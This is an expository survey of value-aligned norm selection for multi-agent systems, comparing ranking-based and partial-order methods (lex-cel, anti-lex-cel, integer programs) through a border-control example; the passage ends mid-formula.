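# Choosing norms for multi-agent systems when values are only partly ranked

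## Norms, values and the ways values can be ordered

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents in a shared environment, together with norms that oblige, permit or prohibit actions. The agents may be computer programs, people or both. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe the research field of the same name as the study of how rules, norms and social expectations shape the behaviour of many interacting agents. Its practical problems include how to write norms in a form a program can reason with, how to put them into force, and how to handle violations. The field overlaps with AI value alignment, the effort to make machines act in line with human values, but value alignment usually concerns a single agent rather than coordination among many. Norms also need not be moral. For example, a rule to drive on the right coordinates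 drivers without expressing any value that a rule to drive on the left would not.

Many norms do serve values, though, and someone has to decide which ones to enact. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, give the example of Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where citizens take part in lawmaking. By November 2017 it had completed 11 consultations, which produced 1,411 proposed articles of law. Such proposals can contradict or repeat one another, and they can serve different values. To choose among them by the values they serve, an authority needs to know which values matter more, and it may have no answer for some pairs of values.

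### Emergence, synthesis and selection

A multi-agent system can acquire norms without anyone choosing them from a list. In norm emergence, agents work out norms for the situations they meet, and the useful ones spread. Researchers often model this with game theory, and the norm may be just a shared habit. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), a stable norm has emerged once a majority of agents follow the same strategy and keep to it over time. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) applies the idea to systems with explicit norms, which agents learn from one another or from an authority. In this framework, a norm has emerged when some percentage of the agents adopt it. The paper also proposes that agents be able to request changes to the norms, and that special "synthesizer" agents turn these requests into new or revised norms.

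Norm synthesis works from the top down, with a designer, or a program acting for the designer, producing the norms. The doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) separates off-line synthesis, which happens before the system starts running, from on-line synthesis, which uses feedback from the running system. In one on-line approach, designated agents watch the others interact and write norms to resolve the conflicts they see.

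Norm selection starts from an existing list of candidates, and the problem is the same whether citizens proposed them or a program generated them. The chooser, called the regulatory authority or the decision maker in the papers, is outside the group and sees the whole list at once. Agents are assumed to follow the norms, since a norm they ignore promotes no value. Every candidate is also assumed to be worth having on its own, so leaving one out requires a reason, such as a clash with a better norm.

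Researchers have only recently begun to use values as a basis for choosing norms. According to Serramia Amoros, earlier work on designing sets of norms aimed to avoid conflicts, keep the set small and simple to process, leave agents as much freedom as possible, or make the set stable, meaning that no agent gains by deviating from it.

### Norms and the relations between them

Formal definitions of a norm vary. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) defines a norm as a pair ⟨φ, θ(ρ, a)⟩, where φ is the precondition for the norm to apply, ρ is the role it applies to, a is an action, and θ is an operator, which can be obligation, permission or prohibition. For example, "Everyone must show a passport" has an empty precondition, the role "all", the action "show passport" and the operator "obligation".

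Their running example is a country that has to decide on the rules for its airport border. It has seven candidates.

| Norm | Content | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | Everyone may cross the border freely | Free movement |
| n2 | Everyone must show an ID | Safety |
| n3 | Everyone must show a passport | Safety |
| n4 | Everyone must pass a security check | Safety |
| n5 | Everyone must fill in a customs form | Safety |
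| n6 | Foreigners must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n7 | Locals must fill in a customs form | Safety |

Three relations hold among these norms:

- **Exclusivity.** Two norms are exclusive when they cannot be in force together. Here n1 excludes each of the other six, because a border that people cross freely cannot also demand something of them.
- **Substitutability.** Two norms are substitutable when either would do the other's job. An ID and a passport are alternative travel documents, so n2 and n3 are substitutable.
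- **Generalisation.** One norm generalises another when it covers everything the other covers and more. The customs form for everyone, n5, generalises the forms for foreigners and for locals.

A norm system is any set of norms picked from the candidates. A sound norm system contains no exclusive norms and no redundant ones. A system has redundant norms if it contains two substitutable norms, a general norm and a norm that it generalises, or all the direct special cases of a general norm. For example, n6 and n7 together require everyone to fill in the form, which n5 does alone.

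In the border example, these conditions allow 25 sound norm systems. One is {n1}, since n1 can't be combined with any other norm. Without n1, the country has three options on documents (ID, passport or neither), two on the security check, and four on the form (everyone, foreigners only, locals only or nobody), which makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 systems, including the empty one. Only seven of the 25 are full, meaning that adding any other norm would make them unsound. These are {n1} and the six systems that contain a travel document, the security check and one version of the form.

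The 2018 paper by Serramia and colleagues had an earlier border example with five norms and fewer exclusions. In that example, free crossing could be combined with a form collecting passport information from locals, whereas in the 2020 version it excludes every form.

### Promotion and demotion

In this literature, a value is a principle that a society holds worth pursuing, such as safety or civility. Norms promote the values they further and demote the values they work against. Serramia Amoros explains that norms regulate actions, and that a value supplies a standard for judging whether it is good or bad to perform an action and whether it is good or bad to skip it. Obliging or permitting an action that is good by the standard of civility promotes civility, while prohibiting that action demotes it.

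The thesis turns this into numbers. Each value v gives an action a one score for performing it, α⁺(a), and another for skipping it, α⁻(a), both between −1 and 1. In the simpler of two proposed formulas, an obligation promotes the value to the degree

(α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2,

a prohibition has the same degree with the sign reversed, and a permission gets a fixed fraction of the obligation's degree. Suppose an agent finds garbage blocking its path and can either throw it aside, perhaps hitting someone, or carry it to a bin. For civility, carrying it to the bin scores 1 to perform and 0 to skip. For timeliness the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. An obligation to use the bin therefore promotes civility by 0.5 and demotes timeliness by 0.5.

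Not every method requires this much. The 2018 paper also uses degrees from −1 to 1, but leaves the authority to supply them. Serramia and colleagues' 2020 method records only whether a norm promotes a value, because they consider degrees hard to ascertain and think that turning qualitative judgements into numbers invites errors and biases. As a result, the method doesn't record demotion. In the 2018 border example, free crossing scores 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. In the 2020 version it promotes free movement, and any harm it does to safety appears only through the norms it excludes.

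### Equal, incomparable and ranked

A value system is a set of values together with an ordering of their importance, and the papers disagree about what kind of ordering it should be. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) classifies the possible orderings by properties of the relation "at least as important as". All of them are reflexive (every value is at least as important as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as important as y, and y as z, then x is at least as important as z). They differ in whether they are total (every pair of values can be compared) and whether they are antisymmetric (no two different values are equally important).

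A strict total order places one value above the other in every pair. A ranking also compares every pair but allows ties. A partial order may leave pairs uncompared. Mathematicians normally use that name only for orderings without ties, as does the 2021 paper, but in the 2018 paper a partial order can include equally preferred values. The table below therefore includes both versions. Its last two columns give the number of different orderings of each kind for two and three values.

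| Ordering | Ties allowed | Gaps allowed | Two values | Three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict total order | No | No | 2 | 6 |
| Ranking | Yes | No | 3 | 13 |
| Partial order without ties | No | Yes | 3 | 19 |
| Partial order with ties | Yes | Yes | 4 | 29 |

With two values, the fourth possibility in the bottom row is that they are incomparable, which means that the ordering neither ranks one above the other nor makes them equal. In the 2018 paper, this means that the authority cannot assess which value it prefers, or whether it holds them equal. Incomparability differs from a tie, although neither value ranks higher in either case, and adding a third value shows the difference. In the diagram, a line downwards means "more important than", a double line means "equal", and the absence of any path means "incomparable".

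```
   v2 equal to v1             v2 incomparable to v1 and v3

   v1 ======= v2              v1            v2
     \       /                 |
      \     /                  |
       \   /                   |
        v3                     v3
```

On the left, v1 is above v3 and v2 equals v1, so v2 is above v3 even if no one has said so. Equality is a positive judgement, and Serramia and colleagues require equal values to have the same relations to all other values. On the right, v1 is above v3, but nothing follows about v2.

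If both gaps on the right are replaced with ties, v1 equals v2 and v2 equals v3. Then v1 equals v3, which contradicts the authority's only judgement, that v1 is above v3. Filling the gaps always adds information. A completion is a strict total order that agrees with the partial order and fills its gaps, so it can place v2 at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

### From an ordering of values to an ordering of norm systems

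The papers on norm selection share the principle that a norm system is better the more preferred the values it promotes. The principle is plausible and is enough to decide easy cases. For example, if two systems differ by one norm, the system whose norm promotes the more important value is better.

Most comparisons are harder than that. Suppose four norms p, q, r and s each promote one value, and the values are in strict descending order of importance, with p's at the top. Is {p, s} better than {q, r}? The first system has the best norm and the worst, the second has the two in between, and the principle is silent. Deriving an ordering of sets from an ordering of their members is called lifting, and the theory of social choice, which studies how to combine preferences, has several rules for it. The 2021 paper by Serramia and colleagues reviews four:

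- **Maxmin** compares the best members of the two sets, and turns to the worst members only if the best are the same.
- **Minmax** does the reverse, starting from the worst members.
- **Leximax** compares the best members, then the second best, and so on down. If it finds no difference before one set runs out, the smaller set wins.
- **Leximin** works upwards from the worst members, and the larger set wins if there is no other difference.

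Maxmin and leximax choose {p, s}, while minmax and leximin choose {q, r}. Adding up numerical scores doesn't settle the choice, because the order determines only which score is larger. Scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 give {p, s} 11 points and {q, r} 5. Scores of 10, 9, 8 and 1 follow the same order but give {p, s} 11 points and {q, r} 17.

None of the four rules suits norm selection as it stands. They assume an ordering of the members without ties, and maxmin and minmax ignore everything between the best member and the worst. When p is better than q, all four also rank {p} above {p, q}. Maxmin, minmax and leximin do so because the worst member of {p} is better than the worst member of {p, q}; leximax does so because the best members are the same and it then prefers the smaller set. An authority that regards every candidate norm as beneficial would rather have both. A method for choosing norms therefore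 needs its own lifting rule, and much of the disagreement between methods is about that rule, including whether a single norm for a more important value should outrank any number of norms for less important ones.

The number of possible norm systems makes comparing them harder. Each candidate norm is either in or out, so n norms give 2ⁿ norm systems, or 2ⁿ − 1 if the empty one is left out. The seven border norms give 128 norm systems and 8,128 pairs to compare, but the authority has made at most one judgement, about free movement and safety. Twenty norms give more than a million systems, and the 1,411 French proposals give a number with 425 digits. Discarding the unsound systems helps, but even finding the largest set of norms with no exclusive pair is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical methods use optimisation software to search the systems without writing out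 the full ordering.

### An example with a gap

The border example has only two values, and the authority can put free movement first, put safety first, rank them equally or decline to compare them. Each option, combined with a lifting rule, leads to a choice between {n1} and the systems built from the other six norms. The example cannot show a value that the authority leaves unranked while ranking the others, but a smaller example with three values can.

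Value v1 is ranked above v3, and v2 is incomparable to both, as on the right of the diagram. The three candidate norms a, b and c promote v1, v2 and v3 respectively. Norm b excludes both a and c, but a and c can be adopted together. No norm is substitutable for another or generalises another.

Of the eight norm systems, the three that combine b with another norm are unsound, which leaves the empty system, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Since every candidate norm is beneficial, {a, c} improves on {a} and on {c}, and any of them improves on having no norms, so the choice is between {a, c} and {b}. The authority's only judgement, that v1 matters more than v3, compares two values on the same side of that choice. To choose between the two systems, the authority would need to know how v2 compares with v1 or v3, and the ordering includes neither comparison.

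## The case for ranking every value

The gap in the three-value example stops the authority from choosing between {a, c} and {b}. One response is to require the authority to place every value in a single ranking before anyone compares norm systems.

If the authority ranks every value, a suitable lifting rule lets it compare any two norm systems. Since the list of candidates is finite, there is always either one best sound system or several that tie for best, and the authority knows that they tie.

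The authority also doesn't have to supply numbers. It says which values each norm promotes and ranks the values. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prefer this to their earlier method, which used numerical degrees.

Ranking every value also takes less work than it may seem. Ten values form 45 pairs, but transitivity settles many of them. An authority that inserts the values one at a time into a growing list, starting from the middle of the list each time, needs at most 25 comparisons.

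Another argument is that the authority has to enact something. If it enacts {b}, it acts as if v2 mattered more than v1 and v3 together. Ranking the values first makes that judgement explicit and applies it to all the other norms too. But this only shows that the authority must choose, which it could do by lot without making any judgement about v2.

### Two strict orders from 2017

Two papers from 2017 went further and ruled out ties as well as gaps. In *Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Meyer and Knobbout gave each agent its own strict total order of values. They study opportunism, which is selfish behaviour that exploits something the other side doesn't know. For example, a seller who knows a cup is broken might sell it to a buyer who doesn't.

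In their model, a value is a formula that is true or false in each state of the world. To compare two states, an agent finds the most important value that holds in only one of them and prefers that state, ignoring all less important values. For example, selling the cup changes both the seller's gain and the buyer's interests, so a seller who ranks their own gain higher prefers to sell. If two states agree on every value, the agent is indifferent between them.

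Each state can be written as a binary number, with 1 for each value that holds and 0 for each value that doesn't, starting with the most important value. The agent prefers the state with the larger number. With three values, for example, it prefers 100 to 011. Any two states can be compared this way, so a strict total order of values produces a ranking of states.

Luo and colleagues mention other ways to derive preferences over states. They chose this one because opportunists ignore other people's interests entirely, so the method describes selfish agents and gives an authority no reason to choose norms the same way. They also argue that agents can always compare two values, because two equivalent values can count as one. This covers equivalent values, but it doesn't show that an agent can order values as different as free movement and safety.

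Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, used a strict total order to choose norms. Here the order belongs to society as a whole. If v1 is the most important of k values and vₖ the least important, the score of a value is 1 plus the scores of all the values below it:

u(vᵢ) = 1 + u(vᵢ₊₁) + u(vᵢ₊₂) + … + u(vₖ).

Each value scores one point more than all the values below it combined, so the least important value scores 1, the next scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the one after that scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Each score is twice the one below it, because u(vᵢ) is u(vᵢ₊₁) plus 1 plus the scores of all values below vᵢ₊₁, and those last two terms add up to u(vᵢ₊₁) again. The scores are therefore powers of two, u(vᵢ) = 2ᵏ⁻ⁱ. If each value counts once, adding up the scores gives the same binary numbers as in the model by Luo and colleagues.

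A norm's score is the sum of the scores of the values it promotes, and a norm system's score is the sum of its norms' scores. Adding a norm therefore always improves a system, as does replacing a norm with a higher-scoring one. In the border example, which has five norms, free movement ranks above safety, so free crossing scores 2 and each safety norm scores 1. Free crossing is incompatible with passport registration and with a form for everyone, but compatible with a form for locals only or for visitors only. Two systems tie for best with 3 points each, combining free crossing with either the locals' form or the visitors' form.

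However, a value counts once for every norm that promotes it. In the seven-norm border example, free crossing would score 2, while a passport, a security check and a customs form would together score 3, so the safety norms would win even though society ranks free movement higher. Whether they should win is disputed, but an authority that wants free movement to come first no matter how many norms promote safety needs a different rule.

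### From ranked values to ranked norms

Serramia and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2020. They replaced the strict total order with a ranking, on the grounds that this is the least restrictive ordering that compares every pair. They rejected partial orders because these leave some pairs uncompared. Their method ranks a few sets of norms, uses them to rank single norms, and then ranks all norm systems.

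The first step, called induction, collects the norms that promote each value into a set. These sets have the same ranking as their values. If free movement ranks above safety in the border example, {n1} ranks above {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}. This ranking covers only two of the 128 norm systems.

The second step, called grounding, derives a ranking of single norms from the ranking of sets. Social choice theorists call this the social ranking problem. An example is working out which people are the best team members from a ranking of teams. Serramia and colleagues use a solution called lex-cel, short for "lexicographic excellence", from *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets* (Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti, 2019).

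Lex-cel puts the sets into classes, from best to worst, with tied sets in the same class. For each element, it counts how many sets in each class contain that element. It then compares the counts lexicographically, so the best class decides unless the counts there are equal, in which case the next class decides, and so on. Suppose there are three people, x, y and z, and the teams rank from best to worst as follows:

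{x, y, z}, {x}, {y, z}, {x, y}, {y}, {x, z}, {z}.

The counts are (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for x, (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for y and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) for z. All three people belong to the best team. x ranks ahead of the other two because only x belongs to the second-best team, and y ranks ahead of z because the fourth-best team includes y but not z.

Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only solution with these four properties:

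- **Neutrality.** Names don't matter. If two elements swap places in all the sets, they swap places in the result.
- **Coalitional anonymity.** The comparison of x and y depends only on the positions of the sets that contain one of them without the other. It makes no difference who else is in those sets.
- **Monotonicity.** If x and y tie, moving a set that contains x but not y to a better position puts x ahead.
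- **Independence of the worst set.** Once x is strictly ahead of y, changing the order of the sets within the worst class can't reverse this.

The last property matters here because lex-cel needs a ranking of all 128 norm systems and the first step ranked only two. Serramia and colleagues put the other 126 in a single worst class. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 systems, so n1 has the counts (1, 0, 63) and each of the other norms has (0, 1, 63). n1 therefore ranks above the six safety norms, which tie.

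According to Serramia and colleagues, the 126 added systems do not affect the outcome. That is true of n1's lead but not necessarily of ties, because if the authority had views about the systems in the worst class, those views could separate n2 from n4. The safety norms tie only because the authority has given no information that distinguishes them. A method that does not allow missing comparisons between values therefore treats some missing comparisons between norms as ties.

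### From ranked norms to ranked norm systems

The third step lifts the ranking of norms to a ranking of norm systems, using a new rule that Serramia and colleagues call anti-lex-cel. The norms are already in classes Ξ₁, Ξ₂, …, Ξᵣ, from best to worst. For a norm system Ω, the rule counts the norms from each class,

η(Ω) = (|Ω ∩ Ξ₁|, |Ω ∩ Ξ₂|, …, |Ω ∩ Ξᵣ|),

and compares these counts lexicographically. With free movement first, η is (1, 0) for {n1}, (1, 2) for {n1, n2, n4} and (0, 3) for {n2, n4, n5}. Of these three systems, {n1, n2, n4} ranks highest, but it is unsound because n1 excludes the other two norms. The next is {n1}, ahead of {n2, n4, n5}.

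Anti-lex-cel works like leximax, but it allows norms to tie and prefers the larger system when one system runs out of norms before any difference appears. It therefore ranks {p, q} above {p}, which is what an authority would want if it considers every candidate norm beneficial. Like leximax, it ranks {p, s} above {q, r}.

The 2020 paper gives two axioms for a lifting rule. Order dominance requires a single norm to rank above any set of norms that are all strictly worse than it. Size dominance requires that adding a norm improves a system. Anti-lex-cel satisfies both, but the axioms don't determine the whole ranking. For example, they don't imply that {p, r} is better than {p, s}.

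Serramia Amoros gives four stronger axioms, and proves that anti-lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies all of them:

- **Simple dominance.** If x ranks above y, then {x} ranks above {y}.
- **Neutrality.** Renaming the elements makes no difference.
- **Size monotonicity.** If S is at least as good as T, then S with extra members is strictly better than T.
- **Independence of the worst elements.** If S is better than T, it remains better when T gains new members that are all worse than every member of S.

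These axioms explain why free crossing beats all the safety norms together. By simple dominance, {n1} is better than {n2}. The norms n3 to n7 are also worse than n1, so by independence of the worst elements, adding them all to {n2} doesn't change the result. The result can fail without this last axiom. For example, a rule that ranks single norms in the usual way but otherwise always prefers the larger set satisfies the other three axioms, and it would choose three safety norms over free crossing. An authority that objects to one norm outweighing any number of lesser ones should therefore reject independence of the worst elements.

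Serramia Amoros also shows that when anti-lex-cel turns a ranking of norms into a ranking of sets of norms, applying lex-cel to that ranking of sets recovers the original ranking of norms.

But combining lex-cel with anti-lex-cel can have odd results when norms promote several values. Suppose v1 ranks above v2, norm d promotes both, and norms e and f promote only v1. Lex-cel ranks d above e and f, which is reasonable. Anti-lex-cel then ranks {d} above {e, f}, although {e, f} has two norms that promote the more important value and {d} has only one. It would even rank {d} above a hundred norms like e. This doesn't obviously follow from the principle that a norm system is better when the values it promotes are more preferred. The problem is that anti-lex-cel uses only the ranking of the norms, which doesn't show that d and e are equally good for v1 and differ only on v2.

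### The dominant set selection problem

In the 2021 journal version, Serramia and colleagues generalise the method to other choices in which someone has to select a set of objects and has preferences only about their features, such as a school admitting students or a coach picking a team. They call this the dominant set selection problem. It consists of a set of objects, a ranked set of features, a list of the features each object has, and a test of which sets of objects are feasible. In norm selection, the objects are norms, the features are values, and the feasible sets are the sound norm systems.

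One object dominates another if it has more features in the most important class where the two differ. Two sets are compared by listing the members of each from best to worst. The set with the better member at the first position where the lists differ dominates the other. If one list runs out before they differ, the set with the longer list dominates. A solution is a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates. There can be several solutions, but they all have the same number of members.

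This kind of dominance is easier to achieve than the usual kind, because one set can dominate another even if it is worse at every position after the first difference. Serramia Amoros proves that lex-cel followed by anti-lex-cel ranks sets in exactly this way, and adds that the definition suits choices where excellence matters most, such as awarding prizes, but that someone who mainly wants to avoid bad members would need a different one.

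The general version also changes lex-cel to count the features of each object directly instead of counting sets, which removes a flaw in the 2020 method. Suppose v1 ranks above v2 and v2 above v3. Norm g promotes v1 and v3, and norm h promotes v2. In the 2020 induction step, {g} ranks at least as high as {h} because v1 ranks above v2, and {h} ranks at least as high as {g} because v2 ranks above v3. So g and h tie, even though g promotes the most important value. Counting features directly gives (1, 0, 1) for g and (0, 1, 0) for h, which puts g ahead.

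### The integer program

To avoid writing out the whole ranking, Serramia and colleagues translate it into an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the authority enacts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Each norm also has a weight, which is 1 for norms in the lowest class and, for any other norm, 1 plus the total weight of all norms in lower classes.

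This is the 2017 formula, except that it adds up all the lower norms instead of all the lower values, so several norms for a less important value can no longer outweigh one norm from a higher class. The 2020 paper proves that one norm system has a greater total weight than another exactly when anti-lex-cel ranks it higher. These numerical weights follow from the ranking, so the authority doesn't have to supply or defend them.

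In the border example with free movement first, each safety norm weighs 1 and n1 weighs 1 + 6 = 7. The program is to maximise

7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

subject to these constraints, which keep the system sound:

- x₁ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every j from 2 to 7 (exclusivity).
- x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 (substitutability).
- x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 and x₅ + x₇ ≤ 1 (generalisation).
- x₆ + x₇ < 2 (not all the special cases of n5 at once).

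The answer is {n1}, with a total of 7. Without n1, the highest possible total is 3.

### The border example under all three rankings

Two values can be ranked in three ways, and the ranking changes the weights but not the constraints. If safety comes first, n1 is in the lowest class and weighs 1, while each safety norm weighs 1 + 1 = 2. If the values tie, all seven norms are in one class and each weighs 1.

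| Ranking of values | Weight of n1 | Weight of each safety norm | Best sound systems | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement first | 7 | 1 | {n1} | 7 |
| Safety first | 1 | 2 | Six systems with three safety norms each | 6 |
| Tie | 1 | 1 | The same six systems | 3 |

For the last two rankings, Serramia and colleagues name only two best systems, {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5}. Both include the security check and the customs form for everyone, and they differ only in the travel document. But the paper's constraints allow four more systems with the same total: {n2, n4, n6}, {n2, n4, n7}, {n3, n4, n6} and {n3, n4, n7}. These require the form only from foreigners or only from locals. Together with the two in the paper, they are all the full systems that leave out n1.

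So a country that puts safety first could require customs forms only from its own citizens, and the method would rate this as highly as requiring them from everyone, because it counts norms without considering how many people each one covers. A possible remedy is the "inclusion power" that Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues measure in the 2017 paper. It is 1 for a norm with no special cases, and otherwise 1 plus the sum of the inclusion powers of the norms it directly generalises. The norm requiring forms from everyone gets 3, and the other two norms get 1 each. If the authority used inclusion power to break ties, only the two systems named in the 2020 paper would remain.

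The result for tied values also depends on how the drafters divided up the norms. Free movement and safety are equally important, but free crossing is one norm and the safety measures are three compatible norms, so safety wins. If the only safety norm required a passport, a security check and a form, it would tie with free crossing.

Serramia Amoros gives a smaller, more balanced border example with four norms. Permitting people to cross and prohibiting baggage scans promote free movement, while requiring passports and requiring baggage scans promote safety. The permission to cross excludes the passport requirement, and the ban on scans excludes the scanning requirement. Ranking free movement first selects the two permissive norms, and ranking safety first selects the two restrictive ones. If the values tie, four systems are equally good, including two mixed ones that pair free crossing with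 baggage scans or passport checks with no scans.

### The example with a gap

In the three-value example, the authority has ranked v1 above v3 but hasn't placed v2, so it can't use this method yet. It could place v2 in five positions, each of which leads to a definite choice between {a, c} and {b}.

| Position of v2 | Counts for {a, c} | Counts for {b} | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above v1 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | {b} |
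| Equal to v1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | {a, c} |
| Between v1 and v3 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | {a, c} |
| Equal to v3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | {a, c} |
| Below v3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | {a, c} |

The choice here depends only on whether v2 is more important than v1. An authority that is sure it isn't can choose {a, c} without knowing how v2 compares with v3. This helps the case for rankings a little, since the authority may have to think hard about only one comparison. The method still requires the other comparison, though it makes no difference in this example.

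### Long lists of norms

The weights grow quickly with the number of classes. A norm's weight is that of a norm in the class below, multiplied by 1 plus the number of norms in that lower class. With r classes of m norms each, the weights from the bottom up are 1, m + 1, (m + 1)², and so on, up to (m + 1)ʳ⁻¹ in the top class. With one norm per class, the weights are powers of two, as in 2017.

With ten classes of 100 norms, the top weight is 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. Optimisation software usually works with double-precision numbers, which represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Adding a lowest-class norm to a top-class norm would therefore not change the computed total.

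Problems can start much earlier, because solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi stop by default once they have shown that a solution is within 0.01% of the best possible value. With only three classes of 100 norms each, the top weight is 10,201. If the best system contains at least one norm from the top class, a solver could stop with a system that lacks a norm from the lowest class, because that norm adds less than 0.01% of the total. The proof that the program finds the best system assumes exact arithmetic and an exact optimum.

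A standard way around this is to solve the problem one class at a time. The solver first maximises the number of norms from the top class. It then keeps that number fixed and maximises the number from the next class, and so on. This takes r runs instead of one, but no weight has to be larger than 1.

The constraints can also make the problem slow to solve. Serramia Amoros timed a program for the numerical version of norm selection, which has the same kinds of constraints for incompatible norms and generalisations. With 500 norms, the solver finished the vast majority of 10,000 random problems in less than a second. With 5,000 norms, problems of medium difficulty took less than a minute. The hardest problems, which had relatively few relations between norms and many incompatibilities among them, took over an hour with more than 3,000 norms. The solver could therefore handle a list as long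 as the 1,411 French proposals. However, these tests did not use the rapidly growing weights of the ranking method, so they show only that the constraints are manageable.

### What the method takes for granted

The main assumption is that there is one ranking of the values and that the authority knows it. *Value-aligned AI* takes the value preferences as given. It also assumes that the authority knows enough to list the candidate norms, the relations between them and the values they promote. It uses rankings because a ranking compares every pair of values, which is a reason to want a ranking but doesn't show that authorities have one. If an authority places v2 above v1 only because the method requires a complete ranking, the method selects {b}, just as it would if the authority had chosen that order after long thought.

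The method doesn't record demotion, so a norm that promotes a minor value and seriously harms a major one still has a positive weight, and the solver will add it whenever the constraints allow. The 2020 paper leaves demotion to future work. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) develops a version with degrees of promotion and demotion. The 2020 version also requires that exclusive norms promote no values in common.

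Finally, the 2020 method counts every candidate norm as beneficial and gives it a weight of at least 1, so adding a compatible, non-redundant norm always improves the system. The method never leaves one out because it is expensive or a nuisance, so an authority that wants fewer norms has to take the unwanted ones off the list before it starts. The 2017 program can leave norms out for these reasons because it has a budget and can subtract each norm's cost from its benefits, but the authority has to supply the costs and decide how heavily they count.

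## The case for a partial order completed with numbers

The ranking method cannot start until the authority has placed v2. In 2018, two years before proposing that method, Serramia and colleagues proposed one that requires only a partial order, so the authority can leave out the comparisons it can't make. A formula containing random numbers then turns the order into a score for every value.

The main attraction of a partial order is that the authority only has to state the preferences it has. Suppose it is sure that safety matters more than punctuality but has no idea how privacy compares with either. A full ranking would force it to invent a position for privacy, whereas a partial order lets it record only the judgement it has made. In *Ethics in norm decision making*, a short summary of his doctoral work, Serramia (2018) calls the partial order an important improvement on the strict total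 order of 2017 because it allows both equal values and values that are unrelated to the rest.

The method also respects every preference between values that the authority states. If one value is above another, directly or through a chain of other values, it gets the higher score. Because every value has a score, every norm system has one too, so a solver can return a best system just as it can with a complete ranking.

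The random numbers can also be justified. An authority with no view on a question can draw lots, and this method does so by using random numbers in the scores. That seems better than pretending to have a view, as long as the lots are fair.

### From a preference graph to scores

The authority draws its values as points in a graph, with arrows from more important values to less important ones and plain lines between equal values.

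In the 2018 paper's example of four values, v1 ranks above v3, v1 equals v4, and v2 is unrelated to the others. Since v4 equals v1, it must also rank above v3, so the first step adds that relation. The second step tosses a coin for each pair of equal values to decide which one to rank above the other. Serramia and colleagues do this to prevent ties between sets of values, and they regard it as fair because each value in a pair is equally likely to be ranked higher.

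The score of a value is then a random number plus the scores of the values directly below it:

u(vᵢ) = εᵢ + the sum of u(vⱼ) over all vⱼ directly below vᵢ,

where εᵢ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and "directly below" means that no third value lies in between. If v1 wins the toss against v4, the scores are

- u(v3) = ε₃
- u(v4) = ε₄ + ε₃
- u(v1) = ε₁ + ε₄ + ε₃
- u(v2) = ε₂.

Unlike the 2017 formula, this one uses a random number instead of 1 and adds only the scores directly below a value instead of all the lower scores. As a result, scores grow more slowly from one level to the next. With three fully ranked values and one norm for each, the 2017 formula gives the top norm 4 points and the other two 3 points together, so the top norm always outweighs them. Under the 2018 formula, the top norm outweighs the other two together only if ε₁ is greater than ε₃, which happens half the time if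 the draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution.

The coin toss treats equal values evenly over many runs, but the authority enacts the result of a single run, in which one of the two values ranks above the other. This can rule out a compromise. Serramia Amoros later solved the garbage example with a numerical method that gives tied values the same score. That version gives agents a third option, which is to throw the garbage aside only when nobody is near. If civility ranks first, the best norms prohibit throwing garbage aside and permit taking it to the bin. If timeliness ranks first, the best norm obliges agents to throw it aside. If the two values tie, the best norm is a compromise that permits throwing it aside when nobody is near. When a coin toss breaks the tie and the numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the same degrees of promotion lead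 to the compromise only about 24% of the time.

Separate tosses can also contradict one another. If three values are equal and each pair gets its own toss, two of the eight possible results are cycles, such as v1 above v2, v2 above v3 and v3 above v1. With a cycle, the formula has no lowest value to start from. Drawing one random order for the whole group of equal values would avoid this.

### From scores to norms

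The authority also supplies the degree, from −1 to 1, to which each norm promotes or demotes a value. The paper calls these degrees support rates. In Serramia's example, permitting a building in a park demotes ecology, but less than permitting someone to cut down a large forest.

A norm's score is the sum of its support rates, each multiplied by the corresponding value's score. For example, the obligation to take garbage to the bin promotes civility by 0.5 and demotes timeliness by 0.5, so its score is half the difference between the two values' scores. If civility is directly above timeliness, that difference is the random number for civility, and the norm's score is always positive. If the two values are incomparable, the norm's score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

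The score of a norm system is the sum of its norms' scores. In the 2017 method of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, adding a norm always improved a system, but here a norm's score can be negative, so adding it can lower the total. Allowing negative scores is also an advantage over the later ranking method, which cannot leave out a norm for doing more harm than good.

Value support is one of three criteria. The solver looks for the sound norm system that maximises

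(wᵣ / R) × representation + w_c × (y − cost / b) + (wᵥ / V) × value support.

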